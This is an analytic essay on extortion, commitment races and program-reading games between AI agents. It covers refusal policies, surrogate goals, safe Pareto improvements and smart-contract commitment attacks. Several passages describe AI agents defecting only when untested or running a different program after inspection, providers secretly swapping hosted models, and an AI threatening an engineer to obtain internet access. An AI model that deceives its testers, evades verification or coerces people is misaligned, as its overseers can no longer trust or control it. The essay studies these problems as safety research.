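If Bob does use a test, it will sometimes be wrong. Let *d* be the chance that it catches an extortionist and *q* the chance that it flags an honest agent by mistake. Everyone it flags loses *S*, and an extortionist who escapes detection gains *G*. An extortionist then expects (1 − *d*)*G* − *dS*. An honest agent expects −*qS*, because of the false alarms. Extortion is the worse choice only if

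(1 − *d*)*G* < (*d* − *q*)*S*

Suppose *G* = 1,000 and *S*, the damage that Bob's counter-button does to Alice, is 2,000. If a test catches half of all extortionists and never flags an honest agent, the left side is 500 and the right side is 1,000, so the test deters extortion. If it catches 40% of extortionists and flags 20% of honest agents, the left side is 600 and the right side is 400. Deterrence then fails, because an extortionist loses 200 on average while an honest agent loses 400.

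The test fails here mainly because of false alarms. With the same 40% detection rate and no false alarms, the right side would be 800 and the test would still deter extortion. Bob could make up for the false alarms by raising the sanction above 3,000, but honest agents would then lose more than 600 each on average. Those who could avoid him would probably do so, and he would lose them as trading partners. If honest agents are just as likely to be flagged as extortionists, no sanction is large enough to deter extortion.

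Extortionists may also be rare. If ten agents in a hundred are extortionists, Bob punishes four of them under this test along with 18 of the 90 honest agents, so more than four in five of those he punishes have done nothing wrong. He also loses 1,000 each time he presses his button, and his victims may reasonably regard him as the aggressor.

At the other extreme, if Bob always recognises extortionists and never accuses anyone else, any sanction above zero is enough. Heavy punishments are needed only to make up for poor detection.

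### Two definitions of bullying

Even perfect detection isn't enough if agents disagree about what counts as extortion. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war. Kokotajlo doesn't think such a disaster is the default outcome.

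The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable. The first maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the second gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent $66.67 and the second $33.33, which is two thirds of the most that each could use. If each agent favours the solution that suits it better, their demands add up to $116.67. Each agent can read the other's code perfectly and still correctly judge, by the solution it favours, that the other demands too much.

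A graded response would make the disagreement much less damaging. Under Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, the second agent would accept the first agent's demand for $66.67 just under three quarters of the time, so that the first agent expects slightly less than the $50 that the second considers fair. If the second agent made the demand, the first would accept the demand for $50 just under two thirds of the time. They would lose between a quarter and a third of their deals, which is far better than a war. The rule is less reassuring where failure means that someone carries out a threat, as it does for Bob.

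Safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies, reduce this remaining harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs negotiating over which values to build into a successor. One demands 50%, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a clause to its program that applies if bargaining fails and the other program has a clause like it. The program then proposes that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, and accepts if the proposals match. The AIs still fail to agree just as often, but if one has misjudged the other, the mistake does less harm.

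The agents might still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Two parties that would otherwise fight over territory could let a lottery decide, but one might want the odds to match its chance of winning the war while the other insists on 50:50. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains how strategies constructed by DiGiovanni and colleagues limit the harm from such disputes. Each agent has its own reason to adopt these strategies, which guarantee it at least what it would get in its least favourite efficient outcome. When the two agents divide $100, the first gets at least $50 and the second at least nothing, which is still better than a war.

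The result assumes that the agents commit independently, can verify each other's strategies, and don't expect others to bargain harder because of the new clause. Alice's example shows why the last assumption matters. Bob can pay her a third of the time without making her threats profitable only because carrying them out costs her $500. If they replaced the executed threat with something that cost her nothing, and Bob still paid as often, she would gain an average of $333 from each threat.

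A surrogate goal, such as Bob's worthless token, avoids this if destroying the token costs Alice the same $500 as destroying his money, because her expected gain from threatening him is still zero. Alice has no particular reason to target the token instead of the money, so Bob may need to give in to threats against the token very slightly more often.

The order in which an agent makes its commitments probably matters too. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making its other bargaining commitments. Otherwise it sets its demands knowing that it has little to lose, and others have less reason to go along. Kokotajlo's two AIs, which committed to punishing bullies after thinking only briefly, might already have been too late.

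## What happens when only one side can read the other, or can read only in part?

In practice, one side can often read more than the other, as when an AI system may predict people who don't know how it works. In the button game, the advantage often goes to the side that the other can read. But the case for mutual readability as a defence rests on the assumption that Alice gains most when only she can read.

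### Four arrangements

| Who can read | Can Bob verify the threat? | Can Alice verify the refusal? | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | Whichever of them gets the other to adjust |
| Only Alice | No | Yes | Bob, if he refuses; Alice, if she can bluff him |
| Only Bob | Yes | No | Alice, if she expects enough targets to pay |
| Neither | No | No | Usually nobody |

Suppose Alice can read Bob's code but he can't read hers. She knows whether he will refuse, but he can't see whether she has connected her button to a device that presses it automatically. A device he can't see has no effect on his decision, and it would cost her $500 whenever he refused, so she does better by bluffing. Bob can work this out and refuse.

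Alice can still profit from targets who judge each threat on the evidence. Suppose Bob's program estimates the chance that she will press the button and pays if the estimate is above one in ten. She can read how it makes this estimate and supply evidence that raises it, such as a photograph of a device she never built. She then collects $1,000 and risks nothing. Conceding only occasionally also fails, because a bluffer loses nothing when Bob refuses.

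If only Bob can read, Alice can install the device and he can verify it, but he can't show her that he refuses threats. She has to rely on her beliefs about targets in general, so she threatens him if she thinks more than a third of them pay. Bob then loses 1,000 if he pays and 10,000 if he refuses. This is the worst of the four arrangements for him.

If neither side can read the other, Alice's hidden device can't influence Bob, and his hidden refusal to pay can't deter her. In a single encounter, she has no reason to install the device and he has no reason to pay. Real extortionists often work under roughly these conditions, so they need other ways to convince their targets. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions carrying out part of the threat as one way to show commitment.

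### When the worse predictor wins

Baumann also reports an argument that when one side predicts better than the other, the worse predictor benefits, because it can make commitments that the better predictor will see and respond to, which is like moving first.

In a simple game, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. If one player knows that the other can predict them perfectly, they can write 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, because $1 is better than nothing.

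The claim fits the two one-sided rows of the table, but it holds only if the worse predictor can bind itself and knows that the other side is reading it, and the better predictor adjusts to what it reads. If Bob has a refusal policy but Alice threatens everybody, being readable doesn't help him.

People may often fail the first condition. Baumann imagines an AI system that wants an engineer to connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if it later takes over the world without his help. The AI may be able to simulate the engineer far better than he can simulate it. If the claim held, the engineer would benefit, because the AI would foresee his refusal and not threaten him. It is also unclear whether the AI could credibly commit to harming him, since it would have no reason to do so after taking over. But Baumann suspects that a superintelligence could make most people give in unless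 they had prepared. An engineer can't rewrite himself to refuse, and the AI may foresee that he will give in.

### Paying to look

Reading another agent's code usually takes work. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do.

Their main example is a saver with $100,000 who is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, the saver and the company split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, the company takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, the saver expects the AI to defect and keeps the money in the bank. Suppose the saver can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox, and the AI can't tell the sandbox from reality.

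This creates a new equilibrium in which the AI defects 7% of the time. The saver simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. The saver gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000, so both do better than if the saver had walked away. The old equilibrium, in which the saver walks away, remains.

Making simulation cheaper doesn't make the saver simulate more often. The saver has to simulate just often enough to make the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and that rate doesn't depend on the price. The price instead affects the company's behaviour. If simulation cost $3,500, the AI would defect 3.5% of the time.

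These results assume that a player who simulates then makes the best reply to what it finds. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits where the results apply, because it excludes threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. The saver wouldn't want to make such threats anyway, but Bob might. The assumption also means that if Bob finds a real threat in Alice's code, he has to pay. He can't refuse, and he can't press his counter-button afterwards.

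The same approach shows how inspection affects such a Bob. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 and either installs the device or bluffs. Bob can pay, refuse without looking, or spend $90 to read her code, then pay if the device is there and refuse if it isn't. In one equilibrium, he reads her code a third of the time and otherwise refuses, and she installs the device 1% of the time. He loses $100 on average whether he reads her code or refuses without looking, and she breaks even.

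If Bob could not read Alice's code, she would gain nothing by installing a real device, and he could refuse every demand without loss. Bob's ability to read it gives her a reason to make some of her threats real, though there is also an equilibrium in which he never reads it and she always bluffs. If reading were free and Bob always did it, she would install the device every time and he would always pay.

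Kovařík and colleagues found the same effect in their Commitment Game. Without simulation, the player who could simulate gets 2 and the other gets 1. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which these payoffs are reversed, because the simulated player can now commit to an action that the simulator has to accommodate. Paying the simulator to simulate would eliminate the original equilibrium. A free, optional ability can therefore leave the simulator worse off. This can't happen in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

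### Reading the policy but not the dice

In the earlier example, the saver learns exactly what the AI will do. But if the AI chooses at random, inspection may reveal only the probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues show in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) that this makes a large difference.

In their example, a lender can hand $100,000 to a robot, which either splits a $40,000 profit with the lender or steals the loan. For $2,000, the lender can inspect the robot and learn how often it cooperates. The robot's owner can lower that rate to 83.3%, where lending just breaks even, so a lender who paid for the inspection couldn't recover the $2,000. Knowing this, the lender neither inspects nor lends, and the option to inspect doesn't help.

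Inspection becomes useful again if the lender can also trust the robot partially, earning $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than 88.2% of the time, the lender switches to partial trust, which is worse for the owner. The owner therefore has a reason to keep the cooperation rate at 88.2%, where full trust earns the lender about $5,900 on average, more than the cost of inspection.

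Bob concedes just often enough that Alice only just breaks even, as with the robot's 83.3%. This protects him only as long as she can't read his dice in addition to his policy. If reading takes Alice any effort, she has no reason to check his policy, and it will deter her only if she already knows about it.

### Changes the other side can't see

Partial information can also be more general, such as knowing which company built the other agent or how it behaved in a few tests. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each possible opponent produces. Under full transparency, the belief gives the true program a probability of 1, while under no transparency, every opponent produces the same belief.

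Their central definition is of *undetectable deviations*. A player has these if it can replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. This has to hold for every program the player might submit and every belief the program might receive.

They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly the corresponding Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. Suppose a player in a program equilibrium took an action that wasn't a best reply to the other's. That player could switch to a lookalike program that made a best reply. The opponent wouldn't notice and would act as before, so the player would gain, and the original pair couldn't have been an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

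For Alice and Bob, the ordinary game can be treated as just their final acts, in which she presses the button or doesn't and he pays or doesn't. Any threat is then part of her program. Pressing always costs Alice money, and paying never benefits Bob if she isn't going to press, so in the only equilibrium she doesn't press and he doesn't pay. If both can deviate undetectably, extortion disappears along with cooperation.

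Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version, in which only the player with undetectable deviations has to be making a best reply. If that player is Alice, she never presses the button in such an equilibrium, because pressing it is never her best reply. But Bob might still pay. If her program presses the button unless his pays, and his program always pays, then neither gains by switching. Alice can see any change Bob makes, so he would lose 10,000 by refusing.

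This equilibrium is fragile, because Alice would collect the same $1,000 with a program that never pressed the button, and Bob couldn't tell the difference. If she might meet a refuser, the harmless program is better for her, since it saves her $500 each time a target refuses. If Bob realises this, he has no reason to pay. An extortionist whose code nobody can read therefore depends on its targets continuing to believe a threat that it has no reason to carry out.

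Undetectable deviations also disable some of Bob's defences. His Guard program refuses only opponents that threaten PayBot, and retaliating against a would-be extortionist requires him to recognise one, so neither works if Alice can change how she treats PayBot without changing what Bob sees. Refusing everybody still works, because it doesn't depend on who the opponent is.

If only Bob can deviate undetectably, he can look like someone who pays and keep his money, so he never pays in equilibrium. This doesn't help him against a demand for cash, since Alice can see whether the money arrives. It might help if she demanded something harder to check. Baumann notes that threats are less attractive when the target can pretend to comply and secretly sabotage what the threatener wants.

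### How many tests are enough?

If Bob can only test Alice as a black box, she can deviate undetected on any input he doesn't try, so testing works only if she can't tell his tests from real encounters.

Even then, one test may not be enough. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that handles a user's money. Investing the money is worth 1 to the agent and stealing it is worth 3. The user runs the agent once in a simulation that it can't tell from reality, and doesn't deploy it if it steals. An agent that steals with probability *p* each time expects

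(1 − *p*)(1 + 2*p*)

The first factor is the chance of passing the test, and the second is the average payoff once deployed. Their product is highest, at 9/8, when *p* is 1/4, so the agent still steals a quarter of the time. A second test would multiply the product by another (1 − *p*), and the best *p* would fall to 0.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies larger versions of this problem, in which the tester decides at random whether to run another test. Repeated testing gives even a badly misaligned agent a reason to behave well most of the time.

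Bob could test Alice in the same way. Suppose he will deal with her only if she passes *n* tests. Threatening him would earn her $1,000, and ordinary trade with him is worth *v* to her. By the same calculation, she never threatens him if (*n* + 1)*v* is at least 1,000. If their trade is worth $200 to her, four tests are enough. But in the original button game she has no ordinary trade with Bob, so *v* is zero and she has no trade to lose by failing a test. Her best policy is to threaten with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so even after nine tests she threatens him one time in ten.

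Duclaux and colleagues repeated their Prisoner's Dilemma simulations with partial transparency to find out how much transparency cooperation needs. Each program now cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would want to cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes.

When programs required 80% confidence, the results changed abruptly between a transparency of 0.47, where every equilibrium was mutual defection, and 0.48, where every simulated population reached full cooperation. When they required 50% confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation if the information was about behaviour, and 0.07 if it was about the structure of the code. When they required certainty, only full transparency worked. A target who will bargain only with opponents he is nearly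 sure about would also need to see most of their code. The simulations don't show whether extortion would have a similar threshold.

### When readings are sometimes wrong

Bob may also be able to inspect all of Alice's code but sometimes misread it. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight chance of error destroys the advantage of committing first.

Suppose the device costs Alice $10 to install and Bob's inspection is wrong one time in a hundred. If he is certain she has installed it, he will pay even when he sees no device, because he will assume the inspection failed. Alice can then save the $10 by not installing it, so there is no equilibrium in which she definitely installs it. If he is certain she hasn't installed it, he will refuse even when he sees one, and she again has no reason to install it.

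Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. As long as errors are rare, Bagwell's example has such an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. Alice and Bob's game has one too, in which she installs the device eleven times in twelve. Bob always pays when he sees it, and he pays about 99% of the time when he doesn't, because his inspection may have missed it. Alice makes about $990 per encounter, almost exactly what she would make if he could see perfectly.

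An experiment in Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) supports this reply. Students played a game in which a leader chose first and a follower received a signal about the choice. The leader's preferred outcome paid her 4.80, while the outcome Bagwell's argument predicts paid her 3.20. Each version had 20 leaders and lasted five rounds. Noise discouraged leaders at first, but with experience most of them made the committing move anyway. When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, the number who did so rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14.

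Commitment may even be worth more when the second mover must spend resources to observe the first mover's choice more precisely. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds equilibria in this setting where the first mover earns more than under perfect observation.

An extortionist who misreads Bob as someone who would pay does him the same harm as one who ignores his refusal. Refusing stops being worthwhile if more than one in ten extortionists misread or ignore his refusal, so Bob has a reason to make his policy easy to read.

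A related problem arises when the size of the demand is unclear. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a game in which one player claims a share of a pie, and the other sees only a noisy signal of the claim before accepting or contesting it. In every equilibrium that ever ends in agreement, the first player claims the whole pie and the second accepts only some of the time, because if the second always accepted, the first would claim more than the whole pie. On a pie of size 1, they agree at most 70% of the time when the noise has a variance of 0.5, and at most 38% when the variance is 1.

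When both players take turns making claims, a player does better if the other sees her claims clearly and she sees the other's less clearly, at least in the equilibria Wolitzky considers most natural. This supports the argument that Baumann reports. Wolitzky quotes Schelling's remark that the advantage may go to someone who "is (and is known to be) unavailable for the receipt of messages". The other side has to know beforehand that this person is unavailable.

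Wolitzky also examines whether repeated dealings can deter aggressive claims. They can if the claimant sees the same signal as the responder. The responder contests any claim whose signal crosses a fixed threshold, and if he ever fails to, both may switch to permanent conflict. If only the responder sees the signal, nobody else can tell when he has failed to contest a claim that crossed the threshold. He would always rather accept a claim that leaves him something, so he has no reason to follow the threshold and, under a wide range of strategies, the claimant can't be deterred. If Bob's readings of Alice's code are unreliable, he may therefore do better to publish what he found, so that she can see when he ought to respond.

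### Showing some things and hiding others

Reading an agent's code can also reveal things that have nothing to do with threats. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could found a profitable company together. One of them would keep her share in a password-protected account. If her partner can easily simulate her, he can learn the password and steal the money. She foresees this and turns down the venture, so both are worse off than if he couldn't simulate her. The problem goes away if he can learn only how she picks passwords and not which one she picked.

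*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers a similar problem between two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers to divide a disputed territory, but it doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and Country 1 could then attack there. Without that knowledge, an attack isn't worth the risk of picking the wrong place. So a strong Country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

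Their solution is for each country to submit a program that reveals its private information only if the other's program is the agreed one. Country 1's agreed program doesn't attack the weak point, so Country 2 can safely let the inspectors in. If either country submits anything else, the other punishes it and reveals nothing, since a country may be harder to punish if it knows the other's private information.

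DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could get while the others punished it and kept their information secret. This includes every efficient outcome. They also extend Oesterheld's method of simulating the opponent with a random cut-off to construct programs that do this without needing their texts to match exactly. The result assumes that agents can prove what they disclose and can't fake it. Like the earlier folk theorem, it also allows unfair outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee that Bob will escape extortion.

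Bob's position resembles Country 2's. If he shows Alice all of his code, she can verify his refusal policy, but she can also learn what he values most and build a button that destroys it. If his refusal fails to deter her, he loses more. If he hides everything, she can't see that he refuses. He would do best to show everybody his refusal policy and enough of the surrounding code to prove that nothing overrides it, and to reveal the rest only to programs he has already checked.

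## What happens when inspection comes late or the code can change afterwards?

Even if Alice can read Bob's refusal policy in full, it deters her only if she reads it before she commits to the threat. It must also be the policy Bob will follow when payment is due, and he must be unable to replace it once the threat arrives.

### Three timelines

Suppose Alice's device fires at noon unless she has the $1,000, and nobody can disconnect it once she has connected it.

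| | 9:00 | 9:30 | Noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal visible first** | Bob publishes a refusal policy that he can't change | Alice reads it and leaves the device alone | Nobody loses anything |
| **Threat binding first** | Alice connects the device and shows it to Bob | Bob can still adopt a refusal policy, but the device won't respond to it | Bob has paid $1,000 |
| **Both bind before either reads** | Both do so | Each reads what the other has done | The device fires, and Bob loses 10,000 and Alice 500 |

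The outcome depends on when the other side learns of a policy. If Bob fixes his policy at 8:00 but Alice reads it only at 9:30, after connecting the device at 9:00, he ends up in the last row even though he committed first. He would have done better to leave himself free to pay.

A policy he can still edit doesn't help him either, because Alice knows that once the device is running, he would save 9,000 by switching to payment.

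Ransomware follows the second timeline. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) use it as a familiar example of an attack by commitment. The program typically encrypts the victim's files before demanding payment, so a victim who only then decides never to pay ransoms is too late to save those files.

Bob's best protection is that a policy of refusing threats does him no harm while nobody is threatening him, so he can publish it years before he meets Alice. But before Bob's designer has written any of his code, Alice could build a device that threatens anyone who ever owns $10,000.

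### Commitment races

Kokotajlo described this situation in 2019 as a commitment race, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. *The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating, and gives in to credible threats unless it worries enough about its reputation. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

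"First" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others, not to clock time. Each agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it decides. An agent that works out another's commitment by reasoning has learned of it as surely as one that reads the code.

The agents would all do better if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the rest. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot or pass it on, and each has a reason to take it just before the other does. In his example of two AIs that go to war over different definitions of bullying, both committed too early.

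Kokotajlo states these claims strongly but holds them weakly. One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that software can bind itself by changing its code, whereas people can't make a lifelong commitment at will. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about reputation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI agents.

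*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 blog post, argues that an agent doesn't need to hurry and can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at the others' commitments and before its decision has taken too much computation for others to simulate.

This is good advice for an agent that mainly fears being influenced. Bob also needs to influence Alice, so he must act before she binds herself, and he doesn't control when she does that. Refusing to look at her device wouldn't stop it from firing.

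Even a short delay between committing and reading can let both sides commit to incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

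### Contracts as first moves

Smart contracts make the order of commitments explicit. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read the program, and its creator can't change it once it is running. The program can hold money and pay it out depending on what other people do.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a game as a tree, with a decision at each branching point and payoffs at the ends. A contract removes some of the branches its owner could later choose, and the owner chooses which ones to remove in a new move at the start of the game.

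In the button game, Alice's contract would remove the branch where Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. This has the same effect as her automatic device, so Bob pays. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a market leader that commits before its rival moves.

With two contracts, the first can depend on the second before the second exists, because it can contain an instruction to read whatever the other player deploys and respond to it. Suppose Alice goes first with "press the button unless Bob's contract pays". A refusing contract would trigger the button, so Bob deploys one that pays. If Bob instead goes first with "refuse, regardless of Alice's contract", a threatening contract would lose Alice 500, so she doesn't deploy one. These are the two stable outcomes of the program game, but here the order of moves determines which one occurs.

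A player who commits first can threaten to punish the other for adopting a defence. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate this with the letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. They imagine an enemy that can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if a letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either trigger the attack by ordering retaliation or leave the country exposed. Alice could similarly set her device to fire as soon as Bob publishes a refusal policy.

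Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Alice's contract can require Bob to deploy one exact program text and so doesn't need to determine how his program behaves.

### Games that commitments can't change

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can deploy contracts one after another, in any order. The button game isn't resilient, because Alice gets 1,000 instead of 0 if she commits first.

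Small differences in design can matter. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published contracts that hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. In the first, both sides leave a deposit, and a buyer who falsely reports that the goods never came loses theirs. Suppose an item worth $100 to the buyer costs $60, and the deposits are $20 each. An honest sale gains the buyer $40. But the seller can commit to withholding the item unless the buyer commits to making a false report. The buyer complies, because gaining $20 is better than nothing.

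The seller earns nothing extra from this, and the attack relies on the assumption that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer to hurt each other. The second design sends disputes to an arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who forced a false dispute might then lose it, so this design is resilient.

A game can also resist any single committer and still fail when two players can commit. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, retold here with names, Alice can turn to Bob or to Carol, and whichever she picks chooses between two outcomes. The numbers rank the outcomes for each player, with 4 the best:

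| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice turns to Bob, who insists on a fair deal** | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Alice turns to Bob, who gives in to her** | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Alice turns to Carol, who is lenient** | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Alice turns to Carol, who is harsh** | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without commitments, Alice turns to Bob and gets a fair deal. If she can commit first and he can commit second, she threatens to turn to Carol unless he commits to giving in. Bob gives in because Carol would be harsh, which is the worst outcome for him.

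Carol can prevent this only if she commits before Alice does. She promises to be lenient with Bob if Alice makes that threat. Bob would then rather be left to Carol than give in, so the threat would fail, and Alice doesn't make it. But if Carol can only commit last, everyone knows she would choose to be harsh when the time came, so Alice's threat works again.

Landis and Schwartzbach prove a general version of this. If a game is resilient when a given number of players can commit, it is also resilient when fewer can. So if some players can already use commitments to change the outcome, letting one more player commit last won't restore the original equilibrium. A designer who has shown that a system is safe when everybody can commit doesn't need to check the cases where only some can, but a system that is safe against one committer may not be safe against two.

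Checking for resilience is easy when there are two players who can see every move, but in general it is computationally intractable. In a large group, agents might not be able to tell which commitments are dangerous until somebody makes one.

### The first vendor takes everything

Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, show how much the first committer can gain. Vendors stand in a row along a one-way boardwalk, selling identical popsicles that cost them nothing to make. A buyer values a popsicle at $1 but loses a tenth of whatever she would gain with each step to the next vendor. (The vendors stand for the miners who add successive blocks to a blockchain, and the buyer for someone who wants to exchange one currency for another.)

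Without commitments, the first vendor can charge only 10 cents, because at any higher price the buyer would walk on to the second vendor, who is willing to charge nothing. The buyer keeps 90 cents of value.

Now let the vendors commit in order, and the buyer last. The first vendor deploys a contract with three rules:

1. If any other vendor commits to a price below $1, give popsicles away.
2. Otherwise, if the buyer commits to coming here and paying $1 on the side, hand one over for no further charge.
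3. Otherwise, charge $1.

A vendor who undercuts the others sells nothing, because the first vendor's popsicles are then free and closer. So each of the others commits to charging $1, and since the buyer can't get a better price anywhere, the first vendor collects the whole dollar.

The other vendors have no positive reason to go along, since they earn nothing either way. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that the first vendor can fix this by leaving the buyer a tiny gain and giving the compliant vendors a small bribe, perhaps by lottery. They thought in 2024 that the attack wasn't yet feasible, partly because most blockchains support only a limited set of instructions.

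*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) also assumes that the attacker commits first, and leaves open which equilibria exist when everyone can commit. These attacks are therefore good evidence of what the first committer can do, but they don't show that the attacker would commit first.

### When the running program isn't the one on display

All these models assume that the program everyone reads is the one that runs. On a blockchain this is true of the contract itself. Elsewhere, Alice could show Bob one program and run another, or rewrite herself after he has inspected her.

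Suppose she displays a harmless program while Guard tests how she treats PayBot, then loads Extortionist once Guard has cleared her. She can then make her threat, but it is empty if she can still change her program after Bob refuses. She benefits most from code that she can change until she has passed inspection but not afterwards.

Bob has the same problem, and with these payoffs his is harder to solve. He will pay if he thinks the device has even slightly more than a one-in-ten chance of firing, whereas Alice is deterred only if she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that his refusal will hold. If each thinks the other's lock is only 50% reliable, Alice makes the threat and Bob pays.

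An inspector can rely on an inspection only if it knows that the code it read is the code that is running, that this code will keep running until the encounter is over, and that nothing outside the program will undo what it does. The last condition is the hardest to check. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that an agent that has made itself easy to read may have changed something relevant in its surroundings beforehand. For example, it could have arranged for someone else to reverse its commitment.

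Commercial language models show how hard the first condition can be. Customers pay for a named model but usually see only its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how a provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model. Text classifiers that tried to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A provider could also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model.

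Statistical tests have improved since then. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) checks 200 answers for ones that the advertised model would be unlikely to give. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 7% of the time. When one in ten answers came from a substitute model, it detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was an older version of the same model, it never detected the switch at one answer in ten and detected it only 7% of the time at one in four.

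This kind of testing is useful against a provider that cheats on many requests, but Alice only needs to switch programs once, for her encounter with Bob. If she switches after he has finished testing, his sample won't reveal it.

Stronger proof requires the provider's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many verification methods rely on access to a model's internals or on an honest provider, which outside users rarely have. Cai and colleagues discuss two ways for a provider to prove what it is running. Secure hardware can certify the program inside it, but providers have to adopt that hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing the model or its inputs, though in 2025 they still required very heavy computation for large models.

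Neither method alone stops Alice from replacing the program after the certified run. Bob would need either a new certificate when it mattered or a way to prevent later changes. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that an agent could use a blockchain to bind itself to a particular neural network.

The need for cooperation in verifying commitments may help Bob. The same post argues that cooperative commitments are easier to make credible than threats, because the target of a threat has no wish to go through a burdensome process to verify it. Kidnappers, for example, can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill their hostages. Alice, by contrast, has some reason to check Bob's refusal, since ignoring it could cost her $500. Bob loses this advantage if Alice's threat is simple enough to verify at a glance, and the post concedes that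 crude automatic devices are well suited to destructive threats.

### Making commitments wait

One proposed remedy, a protocol called Boomerang, makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period. The agents publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain. Before the period ends, each agent submits its final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, in a scrambled form that nobody can read yet. An agent's decision can depend on another's only if the other's commitment becomes binding earlier.

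Suppose Alice publishes her threat one second before Bob publishes his refusal. Under the normal rules, the device would fire. Under Boomerang, Bob can withdraw his refusal if she keeps her threat, so he loses 1,000 instead of 10,000. If he published first, she can withdraw her threat in the same way and save 500. The delay also gives both time to notice that their commitments conflict, which makes hasty commitments less dangerous.

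Boomerang can prevent the collision, but it favours whoever published first, who might be Alice. A protocol that always put refusals ahead of threats would protect Bob better, but whoever ran it would have to decide which commitments were threats.

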